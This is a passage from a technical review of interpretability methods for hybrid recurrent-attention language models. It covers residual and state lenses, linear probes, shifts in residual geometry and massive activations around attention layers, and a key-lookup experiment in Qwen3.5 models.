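Many recent open models are hybrids of recurrent and attention layers. Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and Granite-4.0-H has only four attention layers out of 40. Qwen3.5's recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet, which adds a decay gate to DeltaNet. Recurrent and attention layers add their output to the same residual stream, so a residual lens is well defined at every layer. However, information about earlier tokens is stored in both the recurrent states and the attention layers' key-value cache.

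Wang and Reid included one hybrid model, Nemotron-3.5, in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*. It combines Mamba-2, attention and expert layers, and has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for any token. They fitted state lenses to 23 of its 52 blocks and combined them with the residual lens, as they did for Mamba. They call this joint readout incomplete because it omits the attention cache. A concept it fails to recover may still be in the cache, where the model can retrieve it later. In a pure Mamba model, the residual stream and the recurrent states together hold almost everything the model can carry forward, so the same failure would be stronger evidence that the concept is absent.

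Young (2026), in *S0 Tuning*, used linear probes to compare the recurrent state and the residual stream of Qwen3.5-4B, a hybrid model. The probes used activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would solve a programming problem. At the best layer for each, the AUROC was 0.930 from the recurrent state and 0.905 from the residual stream. Young first reduced both kinds of activation to 64 numbers, so the probes had the same number of weights even though the state is much larger. The benchmark has only 164 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.02, nearly as large as the gap. The experiment shows that a simple probe can read something useful from a hybrid's state, but not that the state is a better place to read than the residual stream.

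*WriteSAE* also applied something close to a logit lens to individual writes to the state. Its formula predicts how much a small addition to the state will change a word's logit at a later token. It multiplies how much of the addition survives the decay, how well the addition matches the later query, and how strongly the unembedding associates the stored value with the word. The formula ignores all later layers. On one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the predictions explained a median of 98% of the variation in the measured effects across eight learned patterns.

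On one head of Qwen3.5-4B and one of Mamba-2, the same formula did slightly worse than always predicting the average effect. Even on the small Qwen model, when Young used the formula to choose directions for given words, it correctly predicted whether the logit would rise or fall in 84.6% of cases but poorly predicted by how much (a correlation of 0.16). Success on one head is therefore no reason to expect that the unembedding can decode a hybrid's state directly.

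### Sudden changes around attention layers

The geometry of a hybrid's residual stream depends on which kind of layer has just run. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured it in Jamba2, a 3-billion-parameter hybrid. After each attention layer, the effective rank dropped and the first principal component took a larger share of the variance, as in a transformer. The Mamba layers that followed gradually reversed both changes. They also write that isotropy rose after the attention layers, but this is probably an error, because by their own definition isotropy should fall when variance concentrates on one direction.

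These swings need not affect what a linear probe can decode, since the probe can compensate for stretched directions. But they make it risky to reuse a probe or translator at another layer, especially across an attention layer. At an attention layer, a raw logit lens might also show a jump caused by the change in geometry rather than by a new prediction.

Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied a different irregularity, massive activations. In many transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream become enormous at particular tokens, often the first. These tokens tend to be attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention whatever their content. Su and colleagues measured the sink token's activations in hybrids with five kinds of recurrent layer and one attention layer in every twelve. In each run of recurrent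 layers, the token's largest activation came immediately before the attention layer at least 99.4% of the time.

Activations dropped between these spikes, but they dropped less in models with a larger share of attention layers. In the 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet hybrid, activations between spikes averaged 18% of the spikes' height when one layer in twelve used attention, and 78% when one in three did. Su and colleagues saw the same pattern in 12 public models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H.

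The spikes can distort a lens reading at the affected token. If one of 4,096 coordinates is 1,000 and the rest are about 1, normalisation shrinks the others to about 0.06, and the unembedding then mostly decodes the spike. Plots of lens results for a hybrid should therefore show sink tokens separately, or at least exclude the first token. Otherwise the average across tokens could rise and fall with the position of the attention layers, even if the predictions at most tokens change smoothly.

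Spikes also complicate erasure experiments. Su and colleagues deleted only the four largest spike coordinates at the input of every attention layer in six hybrids, and average accuracy on other tasks fell by 22% to 64%. If the subspace that a probe finds overlaps with these coordinates, deleting it would badly damage the model whatever variable the probe was trained on. Random subspaces would rarely overlap with them as much, so the usual control of deleting a random subspace would not reveal that the spikes caused the damage.

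The spikes and the Jamba2 result are probably separate effects. The spikes occur before attention and affect a few tokens, while the variance in Jamba2, measured over about 500,000 tokens, became more concentrated after attention. Su and colleagues did not look for spikes in Jamba2, so the layers most affected may also differ between hybrids.

### A query that does not look like an answer

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, give the clearest example of how reading a hybrid model layer by layer can mislead. Their prompts list eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and ask for the value of one key. They cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each layer and applied its final normalisation and unembedding, which is the logit lens. Accuracy on the eight possible values stayed at chance until layer 19 of 32 (counting from zero), an attention layer. At that layer it rose from 0 to 0.67, on a scale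 where 0 is chance and 1 is the full model's accuracy. Scores on six general benchmarks rose gradually with depth instead.

The recurrent layers just before layer 19 contribute to the answer, although this curve alone does not show it. Layers 16 to 18 build the query that determines which entry the attention layer retrieves. Zeng and colleagues tested this by taking the output of these layers at the last token of one prompt and inserting it into another prompt with the same list but a different question. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. Doing the same with any other group of recurrent layers had no effect. Copying the recurrent state of layers 16 to 18 also redirected the answer.

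So just before layer 19, the model has computed which key to look up but has not yet retrieved the value. We expect a probe at the last token to recover the key there but not the value. A lens might not show even the key, because a query only has to match an entry in the attention cache, not resemble a word. Zeng and colleagues did not train such probes or a tuned lens, so these remain predictions.

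Deleting layers would have given a misleading result here too. When Zeng and colleagues removed the recurrent output of layers 16 to 18, layer 19's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, removing the corresponding layers cut accuracy to 13%. In still larger Qwen3.5 models, several groups of recurrent layers help build the query, each for the attention layer that follows it, so a single jump in a lens curve would even less reliably show where retrieval begins.
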